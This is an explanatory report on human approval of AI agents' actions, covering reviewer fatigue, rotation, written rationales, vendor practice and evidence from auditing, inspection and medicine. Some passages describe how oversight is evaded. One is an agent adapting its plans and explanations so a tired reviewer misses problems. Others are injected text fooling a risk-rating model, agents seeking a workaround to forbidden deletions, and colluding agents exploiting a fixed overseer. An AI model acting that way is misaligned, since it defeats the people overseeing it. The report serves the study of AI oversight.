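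Their last reply is to the hope that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to oversee them. They say this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Developers also train models partly on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach a model to write confident plans that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

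Rotation also has a staffing cost, which none of these objections addresses. A company that shares an agent's approvals among four people needs four people who understand the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate what that would cost or how many errors rotation would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

### What companies document

Among the large vendors, Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes closest to recommending written reasons. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for customers who build agents on its cloud, AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions, possibly including several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

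An AWS guide advises customers to log the reviewer's identity and "decision rationale" for compliance and auditing. However, the list of things to log in its closing steps omits the rationale, and AWS does not tell customers to hold a decision until the reviewer has given a reason. A brief note added after the decision might satisfy an auditor without making the reviewer think harder beforehand.

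AWS does not mention rotation either. It tells customers to look for signs of reviewer fatigue and to respond by adjusting the risk thresholds. This changes which actions need human approval, but the same people still approve them.

Written reasons are more established in access-management software, which controls who can use powerful administrator accounts. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, for instance, lets an organisation require a justification from anyone who activates temporary administrator rights. The person requesting access writes this justification, so the equivalent at an AI approval gate would be an explanation from the agent, which many agents already supply. The popularity of such products is therefore weak evidence on whether approvers make better decisions when they have to write reasons.

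No public document appears to show Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft rotating the people who approve agents' actions, or requiring a written reason before an approval takes effect. In Claude Code, as the migration example showed, a comment is optional whether the reviewer approves or rejects the action. Companies seldom publish staff rosters or internal review procedures, so some may rotate reviewers without saying so. But rotation and required rationales do not seem to be standard features of the products they sell.

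These companies do document other kinds of friction and selective review. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, Operator asked users for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it also had a "watch mode" that required active supervision. Watch mode adds effort without requiring an explanation, though a user can keep a page open without following what happens on it. Microsoft has told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

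### The case for fewer approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that repeatedly asking people to approve agents' actions soon stops working. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he told The Register that he predicted reviewers would do a good job at first, then an "okay job", and before long a poor one. He compared them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day in an emergency room but misses a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

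Brandwine attributes this decline to "normalisation of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. His account fits Anthropic's test, in which reviewers caught less as a session went on. But he offered an analogy and no measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that can work without waiting for people.

His alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent remains responsible. This gives that person a reason to set the agent up carefully, but it cannot stop a harmful command already under way. To stop harmful commands, Amazon uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrower permissions generated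 for each task.

Brandwine described agents that settle on one destructive way to do a job, such as upgrading a database by deleting and recreating it. Telling such an agent that it lacks permission to delete the database may just lead it to look for another way to do the same thing. He reported much better results from explaining why the action was forbidden, for instance because it would disrupt a live service. A reviewer's written reason might therefore improve the agent's next attempt even if writing it didn't improve the reviewer's judgement. This would apply mainly to rejections, and only where the reason reaches the agent, as a comment on a denial does in Claude Code.

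Google, Microsoft and IBM made different points in the statements The Next Web quotes, although it presents them as agreeing with Amazon. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that in cybersecurity, AI now leads the defence under human oversight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was promoting AI systems that learn from a company's workflows. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that a person in the loop can become a way to shift blame. All three are dissatisfied with approval at every step, but they do not share a plan to replace it.

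Anthropic acted on a similar view when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, giving most routine decisions to a classifier. The classifier does not tire, and in one test it caught a far larger share of overreaching actions than human testers caught of planted dangerous commands in another. The tests used different actions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to make the decision understandable.

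AWS is more cautious about relying on a model in this way. It warns that if a language model rates an action's risk after reading the same untrusted content as the request, an attacker could plant text that makes the model rate the action as harmless. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final classification, with the model's rating as an optional input. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for a related reason. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate but also cruder, as the saved rule in the migration example showed.

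### Decisions that still go to a person

Few proposals to reduce approval prompts would remove people altogether. AWS would keep human approval for decisions where a person's judgement "actually changes the outcome", and Anthropic's advice on production infrastructure makes a similar exception. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, but still wants approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

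Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should review an agent's actions as it works, because nobody can list in advance every way a flexible agent might fail. This is a good reason to check actions while the agent is running, but a classifier can do that too. A person is harder to replace when the decision depends on what she wants or which risks she will accept. For instance, many of the plans that Claude Code's users reject are probably safe but not what the user had in mind.

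Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recounts an incident in which Amazon lost orders, linked to advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. This does not necessarily contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer who examines a finished change has more context than someone answering a stream of prompts, and probably sees fewer requests. The extra reviews also added expertise, which neither rotation nor a required rationale provides by itself.

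Cutting routine prompts could make written reasons more practical, since a developer who sees three serious requests a day can spend two minutes on each. But fewer prompts do not guarantee closer reading. In Yan's experiment, participants who received fewer prompts were no stricter with the overreaching actions they saw. The EDPS paper warns that when failures are rare, people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant over time. If automatic checks remove most bad actions before anyone sees them, reviewers will still need something to keep them attentive to the remaining prompts.

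## How could rotating reviewers help, and when would it hurt?

Rotation can mean relieving a tired reviewer at noon or moving her to another team after six months, and the two address different problems. An organisation might rotate reviewers to rest them within a shift, to interrupt habituation that builds over weeks, to keep a reviewer and a system from adapting too closely to each other, or to let a successor find what a predecessor let through. A schedule that suits one aim may do nothing for the others.

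### Rest within a shift

Attention can fade quickly. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study involving air traffic controllers, cites earlier research in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work. When attention fades this quickly, the remedy is a break or a handover to a colleague. According to the review *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, monotonous and highly continuous work needs the most frequent rest. For reviewers, this applies mainly to watching an agent's running log.

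Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested whether switching tasks helps people as much as resting does. Ovals flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and 266 students had to press a key when one appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. Partway through, some students rested for just under two minutes, some switched to spotting a target letter, and the others carried on. The table shows how well each group distinguished targets from other ovals, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

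| During the interruption | Score before | Score after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Switching tasks limited the slowing, but accuracy still fell about as much as it did without any interruption. Helton and Russell attribute this to both tasks drawing on the same limited mental resources, which therefore cannot recover during the switch. In a second experiment with 521 students, rest again gave the best results, continuing gave the worst, and the other activities gave mixed results.

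If this result carries over to approvals, a reviewer who switches from one coding agent's requests to another's gets little rest. But the students made a simple visual judgement every second or so for a few minutes, which is a different kind of work from reading a database script.

According to the University of Illinois, its researcher Alejandro Lleras has a rival theory that prolonged attention to one task hinders performance, and that briefly dropping a goal and taking it up again keeps people focused. If so, even a short diversion could help. The letter task was a diversion and did not preserve accuracy, which is weak evidence against the theory, since two minutes of demanding work is not much of a mental break.

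*An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* treats the best way to structure breaks as an open question. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that the decline in vigilance does not always appear and may be easier to see in group averages than in individuals. A fixed half-hour rule would therefore interrupt some people who were still alert, but that is a minor drawback.

### Habituation over weeks

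A reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests will probably expect the next one to be harmless, even if a night's sleep has cured her tiredness. To interrupt that habit, an employer could move her to another agent, give her other work for a while, or limit how many of an agent's requests she handles.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotation policies that stop any one person from accumulating "an excessive share" of agents' pull requests, but they do not say what share is excessive and have not tested the idea. In their data, 52 of the 400 repeat reviewers had each written 50 or more reviews, so even a high cap would have affected some people.

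A cap may also conflict with the way companies assign reviews. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Meta that suggests reviewers for a colleague's code. Its strongest predictor was how long a candidate had spent looking at that author's changes over the previous 90 days. Similar software for agents' code would keep sending each agent's work to the people who already reviewed most of it.

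Rotation also does not reduce the total amount of review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can properly examine, a problem that grows with the number of agents. If five reviewers each get 200 requests a day and swap streams, each still gets 200 a day. Reducing that load would require more reviewers or fewer requests.

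### Growing used to each other

A reviewer can come to share the assumptions behind the work she reviews. If an agent has used the test database every time, she may stop checking which database it is about to use. This is a form of capture, and it can happen even when she is alert.

An agent may also adapt to its reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that keep the overseer from noticing problems. They suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. Assigning reviewers at random is a natural defence, because neither the agent nor the person who launched it can predict who will review a request.

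However, a new reviewer only undoes the agent's adaptation to the previous one. If the agent has learned from many users' approvals what reviewers in general let through, the new reviewer would get the same polished summaries.

Public agencies already rotate staff to prevent capture. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, January 2026) draws on this practice to address collusion between AI agents, such as pricing agents that learn to keep prices high together. The paper sorts human defences against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. It places staff rotation under governance, as a way to prevent "cognitive capture", in which regulators unwittingly adopt the outlook of the industry they oversee.

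Idowu and colleagues propose rotating AI agents' model versions, the partners they interact with, and the AI systems that oversee them. An operator could retrain agents on fresh data, move them between pools of tasks, or replace an overseeing agent before it fits too closely to known patterns of collusion. They reason that collusion depends on stable relationships, and that agents can learn to exploit an overseer that never changes.

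The paper does not extend this proposal to the people who approve agents' actions. Idowu and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual and do not test rotation. They cite a study in which using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents, but a larger or more varied group is not the same as one whose members are replaced over time.

Two of their other points do apply to human reviewers. They recommend some random audits, because agents might learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The same reasoning favours assigning reviewers at random over using a rota that an agent could predict. They also note that AI agents can change strategy within hours or minutes, and if an agent adapted to its reviewer that fast, yearly rotation would be far too slow.

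### Finding what a predecessor let through

A successor normally sees only new requests, so she will find an old mistake only if it causes trouble while she is the reviewer or if someone gives her time to check past approvals. In the migration example, she could read the approval rules that her predecessor saved and notice one that lets `npm run migrate` run without a prompt. She could also examine a sample of recently approved changes. Without these checks, the rule may stay in effect.

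Checking a previous reviewer's decisions is most useful when mistakes can still be corrected. A successor can repair faulty code that a colleague merged last month, but she can't recover a deleted table unless there is a backup. The first reviewer might also be more careful if she believes a successor will check her work.

### Which form suits which aim?

| Form of rotation | Aim it suits best | Main weakness |
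|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shifts | Rest | The reviewer returns with the same habits |
| Moves between agents | Preventing capture; finding old mistakes | May not restore attention |
| Moves between AI review and other work | Interrupting habituation | Someone else must cover |
| Random assignment | Preventing capture | Nobody follows a task from start to finish |
| Cap on one person's share | Slowing habituation | More people must learn the agent |
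| Move after missed errors | Catching a decline early | A few misses prove little |

Moving reviewers when they miss errors ties the decision to each reviewer's own performance. Waiting for real failures could take too long, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that saturation can exist well before anything visibly goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest acting on missed planted errors, which avoids that wait. But a single miss is weak evidence. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of harmful requests will miss about one planted error in four, so a rule that moved people at their first miss would soon move nearly everyone.

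Yu and colleagues propose two further ways to spot a decline, also untested. One, a "streak audit", would send work for a second inspection when one reviewer had approved many pull requests in a row. A streak is more informative when people normally approve less often. If each decision were independent, someone who approved 36.8% of pull requests (the late rate in their study) would approve ten in a row about once in 20,000 attempts. On the same assumption, a Claude Code user who approves 97% of prompts has a better than even chance of approving 20 in a row, so at a terminal the audit would mostly flag normal behaviour.

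Their other proposal is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside data on defects that surfaced later. The defect data matter most because they could help distinguish justified trust from carelessness. Without them, a reviewer who saw her approval rate climbing might reject a few harmless requests to bring it down. But defects can take months to appear, so the dashboard might not show that a reviewer has become careless until long afterward.

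### What rotation costs

The most obvious drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. The outgoing reviewer knows which warnings are routine and what the agent tends to get wrong, and her replacement has to learn this. An experiment at Meta suggests that developers care about this knowledge. Rigby and colleagues changed the software that recommends reviewers to favour less busy ones and compared it with the old version across 28,000 developers. Past records had suggested that the top-ranked reviewer's workload would fall by 73%, but it fell by only 18%. When the software ranked someone first merely because she had time, developers passed over her for a colleague with more expertise. They chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes, down from 30% with the old version.

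Handovers can also create errors. Suppose a migration first copies customer addresses into a new table, then deletes the old one. The outgoing reviewer approves the copy and means to check it in the morning. Her successor sees only the request to delete the old table and assumes the copy has been checked. Changing reviewers between tasks rather than during one would prevent this mistake, but an agent that runs for days may not have a convenient break.

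Rotation can also make each reviewer feel less responsible. When several people share a stream of reviews, each may expect another to catch the problem. Rigby and colleagues suspected that this bystander effect was delaying reviews at Meta when an author assigned a code change to a whole team and no individual. In an experiment with 12,500 authors, the software assigned each such change to one of the three best-qualified reviewers, picked at random. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and the time reviewers spent looking at them did not change significantly.

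The result suggests that several people can share the work and still have clear ownership, as long as each request has a named reviewer. Choosing among three qualified people also limits the loss of knowledge. But the requests came from people, and the experiment measured speed, so it does not show whether the chosen reviewers caught more defects.

### How long should a reviewer stay?

If a reviewer's attention falls during a posting while their knowledge grows, there should be a best length for the posting. A small model shows how the two interact. All its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but can't be used to set a real schedule.

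Suppose that after *n* reviews of one agent's requests, a reviewer's attention is 0.5 + 0.5e^(−*n*/200) and her knowledge is 1 − 0.4e^(−*n*/50). Her attention falls from 1 towards 0.5, while her knowledge rises from 0.6 towards 1, four times as fast as attention fades. Her catch rate is the product of the two.

The reviewer is fully attentive on her first request but knows little, so she catches 60% of harmful actions. Her catch rate peaks at about 77% near the 73rd review and then declines towards 50%. If a new reviewer takes over at the end of each posting, the average catch rate depends on how long postings last.

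| Reviews per posting | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 65% |
| 130 | 74% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 58% |

Postings of 20 reviews do badly because people leave before they have learned the job. The best length is about 130 reviews, well past the point where a reviewer's catch rate peaks, because a reviewer in slight decline is still better than a beginner who starts at 60%. By then, her catch rate has fallen to her average for the whole posting, so keeping her longer would lower that average. Any length from 80 to 200 reviews comes within about a percentage point of the best result.

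How much rotation helps depends heavily on how fast reviewers learn. If knowledge took four times as long to build, the best possible average would be about 61%, against 54% for postings of 1,000, so rotation would gain about 7 points instead of 16. Reviewers may learn simple, repetitive commands at the faster rate, but a hospital's database would presumably take longer to learn.

The model also tracks the number of reviews but not the time between them. Half the repeat reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study wrote 17 or fewer reviews in seven months. At that pace, they would need more than four years to reach 130, and any habit they had formed might fade between reviews. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would reach 130 reviews on the second day, but is the least likely to have anyone to swap with. The model leaves out handover errors, which would favour longer postings, and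 false alarms, which a newcomer might raise more often.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also models a reviewer who tires, but it examines how many requests to send instead of who should receive them. It treats human attention as a limited budget and finds that sending the reviewer more requests can make oversight less safe, because she may approve a malicious action buried among routine ones. The paper bases its calculations on real scored data but does not study human reviewers. In those terms, rotation adds to the budget by bringing in more people, whereas sending fewer requests makes the existing budget last longer.

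### Does lost attention travel with the reviewer?

The calculation above assumes that reviewers start each posting with full attention, which is reasonable if they come from other work. But if a company swaps reviewers between its agents, the new reviewer has just spent weeks approving another agent's actions and may already be inattentive when she starts.

Suppose attention depends on all the AI requests a reviewer has ever handled, so that moving her resets only her knowledge. The table compares averages over her first 1,000 reviews.

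| Arrangement | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| A new agent every 125 reviews, attention resets | 74% |
| One agent throughout | 58% |
| A new agent every 125 reviews, attention does not reset | 51% |

The same schedule that gained 16 points now loses 7, because each move makes the reviewer a beginner again without making her more alert. Shorter postings would be even worse, since she would spend more of her time learning.

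Whether to rotate reviewers between agents or out of AI review altogether therefore depends largely on whether switching agents restores their attention. If a reviewer has become inattentive because one agent's output is familiar, switching to a different agent should help, and the company could keep all its reviewers on approvals and swap them between agents. If her inattention extends to AI requests in general, she needs a period of different work, such as writing code herself, and someone else has to cover her reviews.

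The evidence, including a small cross-agent comparison by Yu and colleagues, slightly favours the view that a reviewer's inattention carries over to new assignments. Approval of human-written code fell, however, so reviewing colleagues' code may be a suitable change for someone who has grown lenient towards agents. Helton and Russell found that switching between two detection tasks did not restore accuracy, but they studied a decline over minutes, and habituation over weeks may behave differently.

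Moving reviewers to other work is safer than moving them to a different agent, if the organisation has enough staff to cover for them. Either move should help if a reviewer's inattention is tied to one agent, but only a move to other work might help if it extends to all agents. A reviewer who later returned to the same agent could also use what she already knew about it. In the model, if her attention recovered fully and she had forgotten nothing, her second posting of 125 reviews would average about 86%. That is optimistic, since people forget and companies update their agents.

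Two people could therefore take turns, one handling an agent's approvals while the other did ordinary work. This would preserve their knowledge of the agent and give each of them time away from it. It would do little against capture, though, because the agent would keep dealing with the same two people.

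## Has rotation improved scrutiny where it has been tried?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test comparing rotated and unrotated reviewers of AI output. The evidence comes from other kinds of checking and is mixed. Inspectors report somewhat more violations at places new to them, and rotation sharply reduces bribery in laboratory games. Studies of financial auditors have conflicting results. Changing people may do harm in cockpits and hospital wards.

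### Reviewers of AI output

Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation without having tested it.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a September study of how people review AI-written code, did not rotate reviewers either. Like Yu and colleagues, it found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience, but the language of the reviewers' comments did not deteriorate, although earlier research on habituation had suggested that it might. The rise in approval fitted a straight line, with no abrupt shift. If that pattern is general, reviewers do not become careless at a particular point, and an employer would need another basis for deciding when to rotate them.

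Existing studies give a rough idea of how much rotation could achieve. Suppose its only effect were to return every reviewer to the scrutiny she showed at the start. In Yu and colleagues' data, there would be about seven fewer approvals per hundred reviews, though nobody knows how many of those seven would have been defective code. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, constantly replacing the testers might have tripled the catch rate late in the test, but testers would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands.

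### Audit partners

Financial auditing has long had compulsory rotation. In the United States, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews that work must change at least every five years (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The audit firm can stay. Since 2014, the European Union has gone further by making companies invite bids from other auditors after ten years (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018).

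Opponents of audit partner rotation argue that it discards knowledge of the client. Supporters expect it to bring a fresh perspective and to make a partner more careful, because she knows that a successor will soon review her work. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, tested these claims with Chinese records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that the auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments are an unusually direct measure because each one records a misstatement that the auditor caught, while many studies have to infer missed errors from the published accounts.

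Audits were better in the years just before and after a mandatory rotation. Adjustments were more frequent in the incoming partner's first year, as the fresh-perspective argument predicts, and also in the departing partner's last year. Because the law sets the date, troubled clients are less likely to have caused the change of partner, although a client could still behave differently when it knows a new partner is coming.

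The departing partner most likely found more because she expected someone to check her work. A fresh perspective cannot explain it, since she had worked with the client for years. An organisation could get the same benefit without rotating reviewers by having a second person re-examine a sample of each reviewer's past approvals.

American data are less encouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit-Partner Rotations and Tenure*, a study summarised by CPA Practice Advisor (2020), covers 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner rotations between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served. It did not decline by the end of the five-year term, as it should have if partners grew careless over time. But a regulator inspects their audits, which may keep partners alert however long they stay.

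The null result had one exception. CPA Practice Advisor notes that announcements of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, were more frequent in the first two years after a rotation. New partners may be uncovering errors their predecessors missed, or some may be making mistakes while they learn the client. A count of announcements can't distinguish between these explanations.

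*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) reports a clearer drawback. Partners at the four largest firms had difficulties in the first year after a rotation, and partners at other firms had them for at least three years. The difficulties also appeared greater in smaller offices and among auditors who did not specialise in the client's industry. Under a five-year limit, a partner who needs three years to learn a client has only two years to use that knowledge before handing the client over. A small software team in which only one person understands the payments system would probably face the same problem.

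Changing the whole audit firm is a separate, disputed policy. In a study that CPA Practice Advisor describes, Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang doubt that changing the partner is an adequate substitute for changing the firm. But the US General Accounting Office concluded in 2003 that compulsory firm rotation may not be the most efficient way to improve audits. Both can be right, because a new partner inherits the firm's files, staff and methods, and so probably some of its blind spots, while a new firm has to learn everything from scratch. A new reviewer of an AI agent is more like a new partner, because she usually takes over the team's saved approval rules along with its work.

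### Inspectors who return to the same site

Clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check working conditions in the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, obtained one large auditing company's records covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety.

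Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so the result does not come from sending returning auditors to better factories. They also adjusted for the number of audits a factory had already had. Factories fix problems, so a factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. Without the adjustment, this improvement would have looked like leniency by returning auditors.

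According to interviews at the company, it assigned auditors largely based on language skills, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. Short and colleagues take this as a sign that assignments did not bias the result, though they accept that an unmeasured factor could still explain it.

The effect is small beside others in the same data.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
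|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or a middleman pays, not the brand | −0.6 |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| The team is mixed, not all male | nearly +0.5 |

Two extra training courses were associated with about as many additional reported violations as a team of newcomers was. The comparison is rough, since auditors who take more courses may differ in other ways, but it suggests that an organisation with money for one improvement should not assume that rotation is the best use of it. Managers at auditing firms also said that sending the same people back makes an audit faster, and therefore cheaper, because they know the site and its staff.

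Two features of the method may make the rotation effect look smaller than it is. The researchers classed a team as returning if even one member had been there before, and nearly two-thirds of the audits used two or more people, so some "returning" teams included newcomers. They also could not see visits before 2004, so some apparent newcomers had probably been there before. However, the effect may also look larger than it is, because a newcomer may cite trivial matters that a colleague who knew the factory would have let pass, and nobody knows how many violations each factory really had.

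It is also unclear why returning auditors report less. They may look again where they looked last time, have grown friendly with the managers, or have taken bribes. Short and colleagues could not separate these causes. The difference matters for AI approvals because only the first cause, narrowed attention, has an obvious counterpart there.

Evidence from restaurant inspections comes closer to isolating the effect of rotation. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied inspections in Florida. After they adjusted for differences in inspectors' strictness, an inspector new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. An earlier version of the paper, covering inspections from 2003 to 2010, found that the gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often.

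Jin and Lee ruled out regulatory capture and the possibility that inspectors changed when a restaurant was already in trouble. The remaining explanations were that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit and that restaurants learn what their inspector cares about and tidy up accordingly. For example, a restaurant whose inspector always checks the refrigerator temperature will keep the refrigerator cold but may not clean behind the oven, where a new inspector might look.

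The restaurant effect is three or four times as large as the factory effect. This may be partly because mixed teams dilute the factory result. The comparisons also differ, since Jin and Lee compared a newcomer's visit with a predecessor's second visit, while Short and colleagues compared teams with a returning member to teams without one. Neither study shows how many of the extra violations were serious.

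In the factory data, teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, although each additional year added less. Experience across many factories therefore seems to help auditors, but having already audited a particular factory seems to make them slightly less effective there. The same may be true of people who review AI agents. If so, an employer would want to keep experienced reviewers and change what they review.

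### Officials who might take bribes

A 1998 German government directive called for regular rotation of staff in positions open to corruption. Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation*, published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Students played a 30-round game in which one player acted as a firm and the other as a public official. The neutrally worded instructions did not mention bribery.

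In each round the firm could send the official a bribe of up to 9 talers (the game's currency), and the official received triple the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants. An honest round with no bribe paid both players 36 talers. If the firm sent 6 talers and the official favoured it, both ended up with 48. If she kept the bribe but decided honestly, she got 54 and the firm got 28. A selfish official would therefore favour the firm only if she expected more bribes later. Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

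Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new players paired at random in every round. Under random pairing, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, a drop of 43.7%, and harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by about two-thirds. The firm offered nothing in two-thirds of rounds.

The effect is large, but two conditions of the experiment make rotation look better than it would in practice. Abbink's players met a random partner every round, and he points out that no real administration could rotate people so completely. The official's job also needed no knowledge, so rotation had no drawbacks in the game. Abbink mentions the drawbacks that a government would face, including extra training and time to settle into each new post.

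In later experiments, rotation generally reduced corruption among officials, but its effect on whether firms offered bribes varied. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers than to regular partners, and German firms responded by bribing less.

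None of these games involved scrutiny, because the officials knew exactly what each choice would do and had nothing to inspect. Rotation worked by making a corrupt bargain harder to keep. Customs services move officials between offices with the same aim, a practice that U4, an anti-corruption research centre, has reviewed.

### Rest from baggage screening

Airport security limits screeners' time at the screen to protect their attention. Under European Union aviation security rules, a person who screens cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images continuously for no more than 20 minutes, and must then stop reviewing them for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

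The detection data suggest that the limit is cautious. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed professional screeners at an international airport for four months, with some working for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate, measured with planted threat images, stayed stable under low or average load. Under high load, they sped up and missed more threats as the session went on. The researchers suggested that regulators consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

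This evidence concerns how long a person can stay attentive. It doesn't show that a different person would notice more if both were rested. It also suggests that the rate of requests is part of the problem. A long shift probably does little harm to a reviewer who gets an approval request every ten minutes, but one who faces a queue of fifty may start to hurry almost at once. Sending her requests more slowly might help as much as giving her a break.

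### Newly formed cockpit crews

Airlines constantly form new crews, and accident investigators have long worried about the first flights two pilots make together. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. Fewer than half had records of how long the pilots had flown together. Of the 15 accidents with records by day, 11 happened on the crew's first day together, and of the 16 with records by flight, 7 happened on their first flight.

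The significance of these numbers depends on how much flying takes place on a crew's first day together. If crews typically stayed together for three days, a third of all flying would happen on a first day, so we would expect about 5 of the 15 accidents then by chance, less than half the actual 11. If crews changed daily, 11 would be unremarkable. The sample is also tiny, and the records may be more complete for some kinds of accident than for others.

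*Crew Factors in Flight Operations III*, a NASA simulator study by Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986), compared crews who had just finished a trip of several days with crews who had rested. The crews straight off a trip were more tired, but they performed better and made fewer serious errors. The researchers attributed this to familiarity, since the tired pilots had just been flying together and most of the rested ones had not.

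So familiarity can outweigh rest, at least when two people have to coordinate quickly. An approval gate rarely needs such coordination. The finding applies better to approvals that require two reviewers, who must each know what the other has already examined, and to an engineer who has to stop an agent during a fault and needs to know how it usually behaves.

### Hospital handovers

Resident doctors, who are still in specialist training, regularly move between hospital services and hand over all their patients when they go. *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined the effect on deaths, using data on 230,701 patients at ten US veterans' hospitals between 2008 and 2014.

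According to Becker's Hospital Review, the researchers compared patients who were admitted before a changeover and died or went home within seven days after it with all other patients. They separately analyzed changes of intern (a first-year trainee doctor), changes of a more senior resident, and changes of both. In-hospital deaths were significantly more common among patients who went through a changeover. The Hospitalist reports that their odds of death were also 10% higher within 30 days and 21% higher within 90 days (odds ratios of 1.10 and 1.21). Readmissions did not differ significantly.

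Length of stay is the obvious confounder. If the doctors change once a month, a patient who stays three days has roughly a one in ten chance of being there for the changeover, and one who stays fifteen days has about an even chance. Patients who stay longer are usually sicker, so the group that went through a changeover would have more deaths even if every handover were perfect. Adjusting for illness removes only the differences that hospitals record. When Denson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a restricted group of patients, the association with mortality disappeared.

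Medical Xpress quotes Joshua Denson, who presented the research at a conference before the paper came out, as saying "We don't know the root cause of this", though he suspected that new doctors made medication or discharge errors because they lacked a complete picture of the patient. 2 Minute Medicine says it is unclear whether these monthly changes are any worse than ordinary shift handovers. The evidence for harm is therefore suggestive at best. It fits the worry that a newcomer may approve or forget something because the person who understood it has gone, but it does not measure how often that happens.

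### Comparing the cases

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audit partners, China | Years around a rotation with other years | More errors corrected |
| Audit partners, US | Early with late in a partner's term | No average difference in quality |
| Factories | Teams with and without a returning auditor | 4% fewer violations with one |
| Restaurants | New inspector with predecessor's second visit | 13–18% more violations |
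| Bribery game | Changing pairs with fixed pairs | Bribes 43.7% lower |
| Baggage screening | Longer sessions with short ones | More misses over time, at high load only |
| Cockpits | Crew's first day with later days | 11 of 15 accidents on the first day |
| Hospitals | Patients present at a changeover with others | More deaths, but not in the restricted analysis |

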